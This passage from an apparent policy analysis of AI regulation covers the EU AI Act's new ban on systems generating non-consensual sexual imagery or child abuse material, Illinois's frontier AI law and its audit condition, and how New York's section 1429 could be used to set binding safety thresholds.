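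Only Europe's review duty has so far been followed by a new ban. Article 112(1) of the AI Act requires the Commission to assess every year whether the list of banned AI practices needs changing. Since 2 December 2026 the list has included AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, and also those that foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material when the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. The amending law mentions the review duty, but it also cites the spread of "nudification" apps, which might have led to a ban anyway. Legislators were already amending the Act for other reasons, which made the ban easier to add.

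Illinois's law, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, has no rule-making section, although it is otherwise the strictest of the three. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a developer can satisfy the law by following a federal regime only if that regime also requires independent audits, a condition that California and New York don't set.

New York's section 1429 has the most unused potential among the state provisions. The office may consider requiring developers to submit their safety plans and to share information after a critical incident. It might also use its implementing power to define what it means to describe a threshold "in detail", for instance by requiring a plan to give a number and name the test that produces it. That would complete the first step towards binding standards for thresholds without a new bill. A developer could object,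 as Supreme Beef did, that the office was setting a requirement the legislature never authorised, but the office could reasonably reply that the developer would still choose the number.
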